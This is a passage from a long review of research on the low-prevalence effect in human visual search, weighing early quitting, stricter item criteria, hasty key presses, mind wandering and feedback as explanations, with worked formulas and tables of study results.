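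If the display as a whole were confusing, people might miss the clear T on one showing and the faint T on the other. This happened on 4.9% of the displays with a faint T, close to the 4% expected by chance. They missed the same T both times on 12.8%, compared with an expected 6.8%, and the excess was largest for faint Ts. The misses were therefore due mainly to the target rather than its surroundings.

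These experiments did not compare rare targets with common ones, so they can't show whether rarity adds random misses or repeatable ones. In the 2007 luggage search, pairs of volunteers tended to miss the same rare weapons, which suggests that at least some of those misses depended on the weapon or the bag. Even if misses are random, observers may still be using a stricter item criterion. In the drift diffusion example, an observer who starts near "distractor" dismisses 18% of inspected targets by chance, and could well recognise a dismissed target on the next look.

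## What is left of the effect when people cannot quit early, or need not decide?

Eye tracking can show that someone never looked at a target, but not whether they would have found it if they had been unable to stop searching. Researchers can test this by changing the task. If people miss rare targets because they quit too soon, the effect should shrink when they cannot quit early. If they miss them because they demand more evidence, it should shrink when nobody asks them whether an item is a target.

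Encouraging people to search more thoroughly has not reduced the effect. In their study of probe trials, Becker and colleagues describe attempts that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly, and they missed rare targets as often as before. Splitting each display in two, so that only half the items appeared at a time, didn't reduce the effect either.

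Taking away the chance to quit also separates two things that the share of items inspected, s, combines. A target has to look promising enough to qualify for inspection, and the searcher has to reach it before the search ends. Let a be the chance that the target qualifies, t the chance that the searcher reaches it in time, and h the chance of recognising it on inspection. The hit rate is then:

H = a × t × h

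A higher activation threshold reduces a, and a lower quitting threshold reduces t. In Chun and Wolfe's model, a and t normally fall together, because a searcher with fewer qualifying items finishes the list sooner. But if the display runs at its own pace, t should stay the same for anyone who keeps searching, and any remaining effect of rarity must come from a or h.

### Watching at a set pace

Hout and colleagues ran two versions of their search for teddy bears and butterflies as rapid streams, in which pictures appeared one after another at a set pace. Volunteers answered after the stream had ended, so they could not miss a target by ending the search before it appeared. They still missed the rare target more often than the common one. Peltier and Becker (2016) also found the effect in rapid streams. *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli* (Eich, Guevara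 Pinto and Beck, 2024) reports it in streams of scenes with target prevalences of 10% and 90%.

A rapid stream gives people little choice about what to inspect, so these misses mostly come from failing to recognise the target or from not paying attention when it appears. In an ordinary search, people might recover from some of these failures by taking a second look, which they can't do in a stream because each picture vanishes almost at once.

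*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes a slower task, closer to a lifeguard's or a security guard's. Forty-four students watched 35 coloured discs whose colours kept drifting and pausing. When a disc turned green, it stayed green for two seconds, and the students had to press the space bar before it changed again. One 15-minute session had 60 green discs and the other had 10, an average of one every 15 seconds and one every 90 seconds. A target was present for about 19% of the 60-target session and 3% of the 10-target session, counting the time discs spent turning green or fading.

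The students missed a larger share of green discs when the discs were rare, and were slower to respond to those they noticed. They could not have ended the search early, because it lasted until the session was over, and they had no "absent" key to press out of habit.

Further experiments suggest that rarity can cause misses in more than one way. When people looked for two kinds of target, they missed the rarer kind more often. Adding items to the display also slowed their search for the common kind less, which suggests that the common kind drew their attention more effectively. When all targets were rare, people again missed more of them, but adding items slowed the search no more than when all targets were common. Weaker guidance of attention therefore seems to partly explain why people miss the rarer of two targets, but it does not explain why they miss more when targets in general are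 rare.

However, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on accuracy in a related task where people also watched for a target colour in a changing display. They suggested that targets had been visible for too little of the time in both conditions for a difference to show.

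Later work has found the effect with a target that people can recognise only by watching for a while. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) showed volunteers 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening. The target was a disc that stayed faint for longer than usual. Volunteers missed a larger share of targets when the probability of a target was 25% than when it was 75%. They had to click on each target they reported, which makes lucky guesses less likely than with a single "present" key.

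Some volunteers also had to respond to occasional red flashes. This second task narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. A smaller low-prevalence effect therefore doesn't always mean that people got better at finding rare targets.

### Letters drifting across a screen

None of these experiments directly compared a search that people could end with an otherwise similar one that they couldn't. Becker and colleagues tried to make that comparison in 2024 with still and moving displays of the same letters. They expected the effect to be much smaller in the moving displays, which nobody could quit, because 76% of misses at low prevalence in the 2016 eye-tracking study had been search errors.

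In the first experiment, online volunteers looked for a T or an L among 24 items, the rest of which were shapes halfway between the two letters. In the still version, each display stayed on the screen for six seconds, even after the volunteer pressed "present" or "absent". In the moving version, which ran for 24 minutes, a new item drifted into view every quarter of a second as another left, and each took six seconds to cross. Volunteers pressed a key only when they noticed a target. The researchers divided the time into six-second epochs for analysis, but volunteers saw no breaks.

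Targets appeared in 40% of displays or epochs for some volunteers and 10% for others. Averaged over moving and still displays, people found 48.4% of the targets at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower. They found 40.2% of targets in moving displays and 51.6% in still ones. The researchers found no interaction between prevalence and motion, so there was no sign that rarity had a different effect in the two kinds of display.

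In the second experiment, everyone searched for both letters. One appeared on 40% of displays or epochs and the other on 10%, so the overall prevalence stayed at 50%. As in the search for teddy bears and butterflies, quitting sooner could not make people miss the rare target more often than the common one. People found 41.4% of the common targets and 36.8% of the rare ones, and there was again no sign that the effect of prevalence differed in moving displays.

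Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, in *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli*, used a similar task with 25 items that either stayed still or moved in random directions and bounced off each other. Each trial lasted seven seconds, and volunteers pressed the space bar if they saw a T. The table compares the three experiments. The separate rates for Becker and colleagues' still and moving displays follow from their published averages.

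| Experiment | Display | Common targets found | Rare targets found | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, one target (40% and 10%) | Still | 54% | 50% | 4 |
| | Moving | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| Becker and colleagues, two targets (40% and 10%) | Still | 45% | 41% | 4 |
| | Moving | 38% | 33% | 5 |
| Peltier and colleagues, one target (50% and 10%) | Still | 57% | 48% | 9 |
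| | Moving | 37% | 25% | 12 |

In all three experiments, the effect was at least as large in moving displays as in still ones, but the comparison is imprecise. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the two effects differed by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is twice the size of the effect in still displays, so the effect could be much smaller or larger in moving displays than in still ones.

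There is better evidence that the effect did not disappear. None of the three differences in moving displays is conclusive by itself, but their precision-weighted average is about 6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10.

The still displays were also unlike an ordinary search, because people saved no time by answering early. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, people did answer "absent" sooner when targets were rare (3.9 seconds compared with 4.2), but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. The other two experiments had no "absent" key. The researchers were therefore comparing moving displays with still ones that already gave people little reason to quit early.

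This may explain why the effects are small. In Peltier and Becker's 2017 search for a T in displays of 24 letters, which people could end whenever they liked, misses were 18 percentage points higher at 10% prevalence than at 50%. In Peltier and colleagues' still displays, which lasted for a fixed time, the difference was 9 points. If the two tasks were otherwise alike, the freedom to quit would account for about half of the effect. But the volunteers and procedures differed. Also, only 34 people saw the still displays, so the true difference there could be anything from zero to about 20 points.

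Those 34 people's false alarms rose from 2% to 12% when targets were rare, which neither explanation predicts. In the moving displays, false alarms fell from 21% to 12%. Peltier and colleagues suspect that people guessed a lot in the moving displays because the task was so hard. Each group had only 12 to 18 people, so a few who pressed the space bar too freely could have greatly changed either figure.

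### Being choosier about what to inspect

Becker and colleagues also mapped where people had found targets. In still displays, these locations covered most of the screen, but in moving displays they clustered slightly above and to the left of the centre. This suggests that people watching moving displays kept their eyes on one region and judged the letters as they drifted through it, instead of searching the whole display.

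Several letters would often be in that region at once, so people would still have to choose which to inspect. Becker and colleagues propose that people make this choice using the same activation threshold as in a still display. When targets are rare, the threshold rises and fewer letters reach it, so a T may drift through the region without getting any attention. On this account, people quit early in a still display because they are choosier about what to inspect.

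Becker and colleagues accept that rarity probably also changes how people judge each item. The judgement might start closer to "distractor", as in the drift diffusion model. Or people might set a time limit for each item, as Wolfe and colleagues have suggested, and shorten it when targets are rare, so that they move on before they recognise the target. That would also be a form of early stopping, but it could happen even in a display that nobody can quit, because the person would be giving up on one item rather than the whole search.

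Either change could explain the misses in moving displays without a higher activation threshold. Becker and colleagues doubt that changes in judgement explain the whole effect, because in their earlier work people inspected fewer items when targets were rare, and most misses were search errors. But that evidence came from still displays, where people could quit early, so it doesn't show that people watching moving letters failed to inspect the targets they missed.

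A stricter item criterion should reduce false alarms, so they might have helped to decide between the two explanations. Becker and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on false alarms in the first experiment. But hits fell so little that a matching shift in the criterion would have reduced false alarms in the still displays by only two or three percentage points, from about 19%. The experiment could not have reliably detected such a small change.

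The second experiment is harder to explain with a single activation threshold. The other shapes were equally similar to a T and an L, and both targets appeared in the same session, so raising one threshold for all items should make people miss more of both letters, not just the rare one. Either each letter would need its own threshold, or people would have to give less activation to items that look like the rare letter. The second possibility is a change in guidance, which would fit the results with colour-changing discs, where the more common of two targets seemed to draw attention more effectively. The effect may therefore have had different causes in Becker and colleagues' two experiments, even though it was about the same size in both.

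The moving displays may not have removed quitting entirely either. Nobody could end the session, but Becker and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers at home could look away from the screen or stop searching for a while. Without eye tracking, the researchers could not tell whether they did. If people did this more often when targets were rare, t would still fall. Online testing also relied on people's own computers, and the researchers excluded about a third of those who completed the moving version of the first experiment, mostly because their computers could not show the animation properly.

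People can stop searching early even when still images appear at a fixed pace. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed volunteers one array of circles after another and asked them to respond when one circle was slightly larger than the rest. The volunteers missed more of the larger circles when fewer arrays contained one. They could not move on to the next array themselves, but Becker and colleagues note that they might have stopped checking early and waited for it.

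One experiment with the colour-changing discs provides some evidence against a general loss of alertness. The researchers measured alertness by testing how well people detected flashes. People were no worse at this when targets were rare, even though they missed more of the targets. This doesn't rule out lapses in Becker and colleagues' longer, harder task.

### Picking the item most like the target

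Experimenters can also remove the yes-or-no decision. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. They called this similarity search. Across three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people showed strong low-prevalence effects under ordinary instructions. With similarity search, the researchers could not detect any effect in the same displays.

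The item criterion no longer matters in a similarity search. Suppose a T scores 60 out of 100 for how much it looks like a T, and the most T-like L in the display scores 45. Someone who needs a score of at least 50 to answer "present" will report the T, while someone who needs 70 will inspect it and reject it. In a similarity search, both will pick the T, because 60 is higher than 45.

But Taylor and colleagues may have removed early stopping as well as the item criterion. Nobody in a similarity search can answer "absent", and people have to compare the items to know which is most like the target. Someone who stopped after 14 of 20 items would not have seen the target on about 30% of the displays that contained one, and would have had to pick something else. So if people had stopped sooner when targets were rare, they would have picked a smaller share of them. Because the new instructions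 could remove both the criterion and early stopping, the result doesn't show which one causes the ordinary effect.

People can pick out a rare target about as reliably as a common one if every display requires them to choose. Rarity therefore doesn't make targets harder to see in a way that people can't overcome. The activation threshold also doesn't seem to rise just because targets seldom appear. This is compatible with Chun and Wolfe's model, because the threshold in that model rises after correct "absent" answers, which nobody gives in a similarity search.

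Similarity search is a flawed way to screen luggage because the screener would pick an object from every bag. At 1% prevalence, 990 of every 1,000 bags contain no weapon, so somebody would then have to decide which of the 1,000 chosen objects were weapons.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva asked volunteers to click on the most T-like object among shapes that were nearly Ts. Some volunteers then also had to decide whether the object they had chosen was a true T. The effect returned in this second answer. When true Ts were rare, people were less likely to accept one they had already picked out.

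They found the same with road videos. Volunteers clicked on the most hazardous place in each clip, then said whether a driver would need to respond to the hazard. The volunteers located hazards equally well whether they were rare or common, but were less likely to say that a rare one needed a response.

These experiments isolate the item criterion better than an ordinary search can. Someone who clicks on a true T has already selected it and reached it in time, so a and t no longer matter. If they then deny that it is a T, the error must lie in the judgement or the answer. In the earlier example, a person who needs a score of 70 would click on the T with a score of 60, then answer "no" when asked whether it is a T.

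A stricter criterion may not be the only reason for the second result. When targets are rare, the right answer to the follow-up question is nearly always "no", and some people may give it out of habit. In the road videos, people might also have changed what they counted as a hazard needing a response. Even so, both experiments show that rarity can make people reject targets without making them search less.

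A person who has to nominate a candidate in every display will inspect some targets that they would otherwise never have reached. The follow-up question can therefore reveal a strict criterion, but it can't show how often a strict criterion causes misses in an ordinary search, or how many targets people would have missed by stopping too soon.

### The versions that survive

Early quitting can't be the whole explanation, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones even in rapid streams and continuous displays that they cannot end. It can still add to the misses when people control how long they search, as they do in most experiments on the low-prevalence effect. A broader version of the explanation is also possible, in which rarity leads people to attend to fewer items, or to spend less time on each, whether or not they can end the search. Becker and colleagues' activation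 threshold is one way this could work, but nobody has yet measured it directly in moving displays.

The evidence still supports a stricter item criterion, but in a more specific form, as a reluctance to accept a target that the person has already picked out. Gillies and Kosovicheva used a follow-up question to show that this reluctance can produce a low-prevalence effect without any difference in searching. But it can't explain Rich and colleagues' finding that people inspect fewer items on empty displays when targets are rare.

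## Could hasty key presses or a wandering mind explain the misses instead?

Both explanations assume that a person who presses "absent" is trying to find the target and believes it isn't there. But someone who has pressed the same key hundreds of times might press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late, or their mind might wander from the task. In either case, people could miss rare targets more often without changing their item criterion or quitting threshold.

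### Taking back the last answer

Fleck and Mitroff designed their tool-search experiment to test whether people were pressing the wrong key. Besides the ten volunteers who could not change an answer, they tested ten who could reverse their last one by pressing the Escape key during the next trial. Nobody told these ten when they had made a mistake, so they could correct only the mistakes they noticed, not those where they had never seen the hammer or had taken it for a toy.

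| Prevalence | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections | Share of misses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 27% | 10% | 63% |

Before corrections, these volunteers missed about as many tools as the other group, which missed 10%, 19% and 31%. After corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. About 94% of the corrections fixed a miss, so volunteers were not changing their answers at random. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action, in which people see the target but answer too quickly.

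The corrections shrank the difference in misses between 50% and 2% prevalence from 19 percentage points to 6, so about a third of it remained. Each volunteer saw only 20 tools in the 2% block, and a test on ten people could easily fail to detect a 6-point difference.

To include wrong key presses in the earlier formula for the hit rate, let r be the chance that someone who has recognised a target presses the right key:

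H = s × h × r

Here s is still the share of items inspected, h is the chance of recognising an inspected target, and r is the chance of then pressing the right key. Suppose every corrected miss was a wrong key press and every uncorrected one was not. Then, as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, s × h fell from 96% to 90% and r fell from 96% to 81%. On that assumption, wrong key presses account for most of the effect in this task, and a stricter criterion and a search that ends too soon together account for the rest.

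But a corrected miss may not have been a wrong key press. Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that an image of the display might linger after the display disappears. A volunteer who stopped searching too soon could find the hammer in that image and correct the answer. Volunteers might also have reconsidered shapes they had rejected. They can't often have switched to "present" because of a merely doubtful shape, though, since their false-alarm rate in the 2% block was only 0.03%.

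Response times are some further evidence that volunteers sometimes knew they had made a mistake, as Fleck and Mitroff argue. In the group that could not correct answers, volunteers took 161 milliseconds longer on the trial after a missed rare tool than on the trial before it. But misses tended to follow unusually fast answers, so the answer after a miss would probably have been slower anyway.

A habit of pressing "absent", rather than a stricter item criterion, may also explain part of the drop in false alarms at low prevalence. In a search this easy, some of the few false alarms were probably accidental presses of the "present" key, which should become rarer as pressing "absent" becomes automatic.

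### Which searches produce these mistakes

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They let people correct their answers in a simulated baggage search, where overlapping objects made weapons much harder to recognise than a hammer on a white background. People still missed more weapons when weapons were rare. Being able to correct an answer does little to help someone who mistook a knife for a pen, because they don't know they made a mistake.

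Rich and colleagues' 2008 study, which found that people inspect fewer items when targets are rare, also tested the key-press explanation. In one experiment, volunteers had to wait a minimum time before they could answer. This delay should prevent most wrong key presses in an easy search, because the target will have caught the searcher's attention before the key works. The delay removed the low-prevalence effect when the target stood out from the other items, but not in the slow search for a T among Ls.

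In another of their experiments, every display contained a target, and volunteers reported its orientation. When there were two possible orientations, they made more mistakes on the rare one. When there were four, the effect disappeared. Nobody could answer "absent" in this task, so a bias toward that answer can't explain the mistakes. Volunteers may have pressed the more common key out of habit, or guessed the more common orientation when they had not found the target.

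Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list wrong key presses as one cause of misses, alongside early quitting and a shift in criterion. The habit explanation also does not easily account for two earlier results: people miss more targets when targets are rare even if there is no "absent" key, and Wolfe and Van Wert's volunteers did not get faster at pressing "present" when nearly every bag contained a target.

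In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, Durgin, McDaniel and Moher (2026) had volunteers look for a vertical line among tilted ones. In one condition they had to press three different keys to answer "absent" and one to answer "present", and in the other condition this was reversed. Volunteers missed fewer targets, and took longer over displays without a target, when "absent" required three keys.

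Durgin and colleagues suggest that people put off quitting to avoid the extra effort of pressing three keys. But it is also hard to press three different keys by accident, and someone who notices the target after the first press may have time to stop. Longer searches, fewer wrong key presses, or both could therefore explain why people missed fewer targets. Since one answer always took more effort to enter than the other, part of the difference could also come from people avoiding "present" when it required three keys. The experiment varied effort, not prevalence, so it doesn't show how much early quitting or wrong key presses add to the low-prevalence effect.

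Wrong key presses are therefore a good explanation for many misses when the target is obvious once seen, people answer quickly, and they can't take an answer back. Where targets are hard to find or easily mistaken for something else, most of the effect needs another explanation. Airport screening falls in between. According to research that Fleck and Mitroff cite, screeners spend an average of only 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, which leaves room for hasty answers, but many weapons in an X-ray image are far from obvious. Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting screeners rewind the belt, which would help them correct the mistakes they notice.

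### Thinking about something else

A long run of displays with no target is boring, and bored people tend to think about other things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether this could explain the low-prevalence effect. They recruited 71 people online and randomly assigned each to a target prevalence of 10% or 50%. Each person searched displays of 16 letters for a T of a particular colour among Ls of many colours. They analysed the results of the 60 people who met their standards for completeness and effort, 27 in the 10% group and 33 in the 50% group.

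Each person completed 1,420 searches and, after about one in four, reported whether they had been "thinking about the search task" or "thinking about something else". To encourage honesty, they were told that everybody's mind wanders. The questions had to be this frequent because at 10% prevalence each person saw only 142 targets, about 35 of which were followed by a question.

As usual, when targets were rare, people missed a larger share of them and answered "absent" faster. People also missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare.

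Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of the misses. In some, prevalence could affect misses directly. In others, it could affect them by making people's minds wander more, and the rest included both effects or neither. The model that best accounted for the misses included mind wandering but no effect of prevalence, direct or indirect. Models without mind wandering did far worse. Similar comparisons for false alarms and response times also favoured models with mind wandering, and including prevalence usually improved them little.

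Dewis and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They think rarity causes misses partly by making minds wander and partly directly. They point out that the winning models often had only a small margin, and that two decades of other evidence would be hard to explain if mind wandering were the only cause.

### Does the best model explain the effect?

For mind wandering to explain why people miss rare targets, rarity must make minds wander more, and mind wandering must make people miss more. Let w be the share of trials on which a person's mind wanders, m₁ the miss rate when they are concentrating, and m₂ the miss rate when they are not. The overall miss rate is:

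m = (1 − w) × m₁ + w × m₂

In the following made-up example, rarity affects all three quantities:

| | Mind wanders (w) | Misses when concentrating (m₁) | Misses when mind wanders (m₂) | All misses (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common targets | 30% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Rare targets | 40% | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| Rare targets, if rarity only made minds wander more | 40% | 10% | 20% | 14% |

Mind wandering doubles the miss rate at both prevalences, so it strongly predicts who will miss which target. But the increase in mind wandering when targets are rare accounts for only 1 of the 15 extra percentage points. If nobody's mind ever wandered, the miss rate would still be 10 points higher for rare targets than for common ones. The strong link between mind wandering and misses is therefore not enough to explain why rare targets are missed more often.

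The model that best explained the misses included no effect of rarity on mind wandering and no direct effect of rarity on misses. Such a model can predict which trials a person will get wrong, but it can't explain why people who search for rare targets miss more of them.

The design of the models may explain why prevalence seemed to add so little. Each person searched at only one prevalence, and every model included a separate baseline accuracy for each person. If rarity made someone less accurate, a low baseline could account for it. Adding prevalence would then do little to improve the model's predictions, even if prevalence had caused the difference in accuracy.

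The estimates from the model that included everything give more support to a direct effect of prevalence. On the log-odds scale, where zero means no effect, mind wandering lowered accuracy on displays with a target by 0.72 (interval 0.60 to 0.83), and higher prevalence raised it by 0.58 (0.37 to 0.80). So prevalence still made a clear difference with mind wandering in the model. This model also predicted almost as accurately as the best one, with a difference of 0.3 and a standard error of 2.4.

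The evidence that rarity makes minds wander is mixed. At low prevalence, people reported more mind wandering on displays with a target, but not clearly more on displays without one. This is puzzling because people don't know before a display appears whether it will contain a target, so boredom should have affected both kinds. Displays without a target also made up 90% of the trials at low prevalence, and long runs of them were supposed to make people's minds wander.

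People's reports may also depend on how well they thought they had done. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, so that people would not learn of their mistakes and blame them on mind wandering. But people can notice misses without feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did when they corrected 63% of theirs at 2% prevalence. A person who presses "absent", notices the T too late and is then asked what they were thinking about might well answer "something else", which could explain some of the link between mind wandering and misses.

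The bias could also run in the other direction, so that the study underestimates how much mind wandering contributes to misses. Dewis and colleagues suspect that their frequent questions drew people's attention back to the task, so minds may wander more in an ordinary search. They also used simple letters as targets, which people often found even when their minds had wandered. A weapon hidden in a suitcase might be much harder to notice when the searcher's mind is wandering.

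### Different effects on false alarms and response times

Mind wandering and target rarity both increase misses, but they have opposite effects on two other measures. The table compares their effects with those that a habit of pressing "absent" should have in an easy search.

| | Misses | False alarms | "Absent" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | More | Fewer | Faster |
| Mind wandering in Dewis and colleagues' experiment | More | More | Slower |
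| A habit of pressing "absent" | More | Fewer | Faster |

A habit of hasty key presses fits all three measures, so researchers needed corrections and enforced delays to separate it from the main explanations. Mind wandering fits only the first measure. If rarity caused misses only by making minds wander, false alarms should also have risen when targets became rare. More misses and more false alarms together would mean lower sensitivity (d′), but sensitivity hardly changed with prevalence in the meta-analyses.

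Mind wandering also can't explain why people gave correct "absent" answers faster when targets were rare. It slowed these answers slightly, and the estimated effect of rarity in the opposite direction was about five times as large. If people at low prevalence had differed only in how often their minds wandered, they would have taken longer to give up. Mind wandering may even hide some of the effect of early quitting by slowing a few of these answers.

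Dewis and colleagues suggest that mind wandering might instead explain the eye-tracking results, in which people were slower to find and recognise rare targets and sometimes looked straight at them without reporting them. A distracted person might process everything more slowly and less accurately. But Peltier and Becker found that people spent longer on rare targets and less time on distractors. A general slowdown should have increased both times.

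### Do mistakes come in clumps?

Researchers can also look for lapses of attention without relying on self-reports. If people sometimes enter a state in which they make more mistakes, their mistakes should cluster in time. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, looked for this pattern in data from several earlier experiments.

If mistakes happen at random with a probability e on each trial, the probability that the next one comes exactly k trials later is:

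e × (1 − e)^(k − 1)

At an error rate of 5%, for example, the chance of another mistake within the next five trials is about 23%. Wolfe and Choi found more mistakes soon after an earlier one than this formula predicts, especially in tasks without feedback. With feedback, the excess was smaller or absent, perhaps because learning of a mistake brings a person's attention back.

This supports the idea that people have bad spells, without relying on their reports of their own thoughts. But a low quitting threshold could produce the same pattern. In Chun and Wolfe's model, people search more thoroughly after learning that they missed a target. If they never learn of the miss, they keep searching too briefly and are likely to miss the next target as well. Without a measure of attention, we can't tell from clumps of mistakes whether someone's mind had wandered or they were concentrating but quitting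 too soon.

Hout and colleagues' search for teddy bears and butterflies is a stronger test. It mixed rare and common targets in the same session, so people's minds should have wandered equally often on displays with either kind, yet they missed the rare kind more often. Lapses of attention could make people miss more targets of both kinds, but rarity must also have changed how they recognised or judged the rare ones.

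## How do feedback and beliefs about rarity change the criterion and the stopping point?

Rarity can change how people search and judge only if they notice it. They may learn how common targets are from feedback, instructions or how often they find one. When volunteers in Ishibashi and colleagues' luggage searches received feedback, they estimated the prevalence at 7%, 55% and 92% on average, when the true figures were 6%, 50% and 94%. Researchers can vary what people learn about prevalence to test whether this changes the item criterion, the quitting threshold or both.

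### When rarity makes people less strict

Rarity can also have the opposite of its usual effect, making people more willing to say a target is present. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Levari and others in which people saw dots one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. They got no feedback on their answers. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. They also judged more faces threatening and more research proposals unethical when threatening faces and unethical proposals became rare. Levari and others called this prevalence-induced concept change. A screener who reacted to rare weapons in this way would stop more harmless bags.

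Lyu and colleagues suspected that the missing feedback explained the difference. They showed 51 people dots from the same range of colours for half a second each. Everyone did the task once with feedback after each trial and once without. Each time, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the next 400 did, and people weren't told about the change. Once blue dots were rare, people became less likely to call a dot of a given colour blue if they got feedback, and more likely if they didn't. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either case. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results.

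These tasks have only one item to judge, so nobody can miss a target by ending a search too soon. The results therefore concern the item criterion, and they show that rarity can move it in either direction.

Lyu and colleagues think people try to behave the same way throughout, but monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they know only how often they have given each answer. If they notice they are seldom answering "blue", they may suspect they have become too strict. With feedback, they see their mistakes. When targets are rare, most of these mistakes are false alarms, so people become stricter to avoid them.

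The next table shows this for an observer with a d′ of 2. The criterion is the same in the first two rows. In the third, the observer adjusts it until misses and false alarms are equally frequent. In the fourth, the observer adjusts it until half of all answers are "present" again.

| | c | Misses per 1,000 trials | False alarms per 1,000 trials | "Present" answers | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
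| 50% prevalence | 0 | 79 | 79 | 50% | 16% |
| 10% prevalence, same criterion | 0 | 16 | 143 | 23% | 16% |
| 10% prevalence, equal numbers of errors | 0.72 | 39 | 39 | 10% | 39% |
| 10% prevalence, as many "present" answers as before | −0.87 | 3 | 403 | 50% | 3% |

Real shifts needn't be as large as these, but the two habits pull in opposite directions, as the experiments found.

People seem to keep a criterion they learned from feedback. Those who first sorted shapes with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped, and did not become looser when the rounded shapes they were looking for became rare again. With feedback, people also sometimes rejected the clearest targets when targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues doubt that these people were pressing the wrong key out of habit, because people who started without feedback did not have this problem, even though rare targets should have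 encouraged the same habit in them.

In the colour experiment, answers were about 30 milliseconds faster when blue dots were rare, both with feedback and without. People sped up whether their criterion became stricter or looser. But the rare condition always came later, so practice may explain the faster answers.

### Road hazards and blood cells

In more realistic tasks, removing feedback has weakened the shift towards a stricter criterion but has not reliably reversed it. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that called for immediate action. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked on a scale from 0 to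 1.

Song and Wolfe used these ratings to find how dangerous a clip had to look before people were equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard". When hazards were rare, that point was 0.30 higher with full feedback and 0.13 higher without feedback, and the smaller shift was still statistically significant. In their review of earlier work, Caruso and colleagues describe the effect as appearing only with feedback, which is true of the miss rates when Song and Wolfe divided the hazards into four levels of danger, but not of the overall shift.

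Another group of drivers received feedback only when they missed a hazard, and their shift was 0.23. These drivers never learned about their false alarms, so a wish to avoid false alarms can't easily explain why they became stricter. They could still work out that hazards were rare, because most of their "no hazard" answers drew no feedback. Knowing that targets are rare may matter more than balancing the two kinds of error, although each of these groups had only 16 people.

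Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Participants viewed white blood cells one at a time and identified blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The prevalence of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% without warning. With feedback, both groups became stricter, the professionals less so. Without feedback, the measured criterion (c) barely moved. Among participants who had not yet received feedback in the main task, it went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Neither change was statistically significant.

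The professionals were already leaning towards "absent" when they began (c = 0.37), perhaps because of their experience at work. Novices who did the task with feedback first carried a strict criterion into the part without feedback. Their c was 0.89 even though half the cells were now blast cells, and it showed no sign of relaxing over the next 120 trials. Someone who has learned that targets are rare may therefore stay strict after targets become common, if nobody points out the misses.

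These tasks show how feedback affects judgement, but not how it affects the decision to stop searching. Cox measured both in a search for a T among Ls, with targets present on 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and answered "absent" faster when targets were rare. Among the 98 people without feedback, neither misses nor "absent" times changed reliably, but false alarms rose when targets were rare. Both explanations may therefore depend on feedback in this task.

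Feedback isn't needed in every search. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed a larger share of tools when tools were rare, even without feedback, but the experimenters had warned them about the rarity. The blood-cell study cites other experiments in which people became stricter without feedback because they already knew the prevalence. People can also work out the prevalence for themselves when they are sure of their answers, as they usually are after finding a hammer. That can't fully explain Cox's result, because a T is also easy to recognise once found. Another possible reason is that a prevalence of 20% is not especially low.

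### Telling people that they have missed something

If people become stricter because they see few misses and many false alarms, telling them they missed more targets than they did should make them less strict. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues tested this in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) by telling volunteers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The volunteers found more of the rare targets and raised more false alarms.

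Misses fell and false alarms rose, as expected if the item criterion had become looser. Searching for longer after each reported miss could also have contributed, but it should add only a few false alarms, so it is a less natural explanation for their increase.

Schwark and colleagues suggest that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms, as in the third row of the table, but this is at best a rough description of what people do. It fits Ishibashi and colleagues' results at 6% prevalence, where their averages imply about 2.7 misses and 2.3 false alarms in 300 bags, but at 94% the averages imply about 5.6 misses and 1.2 false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, who had no feedback to help them balance their errors, made about ten misses for every false alarm at 2% prevalence.

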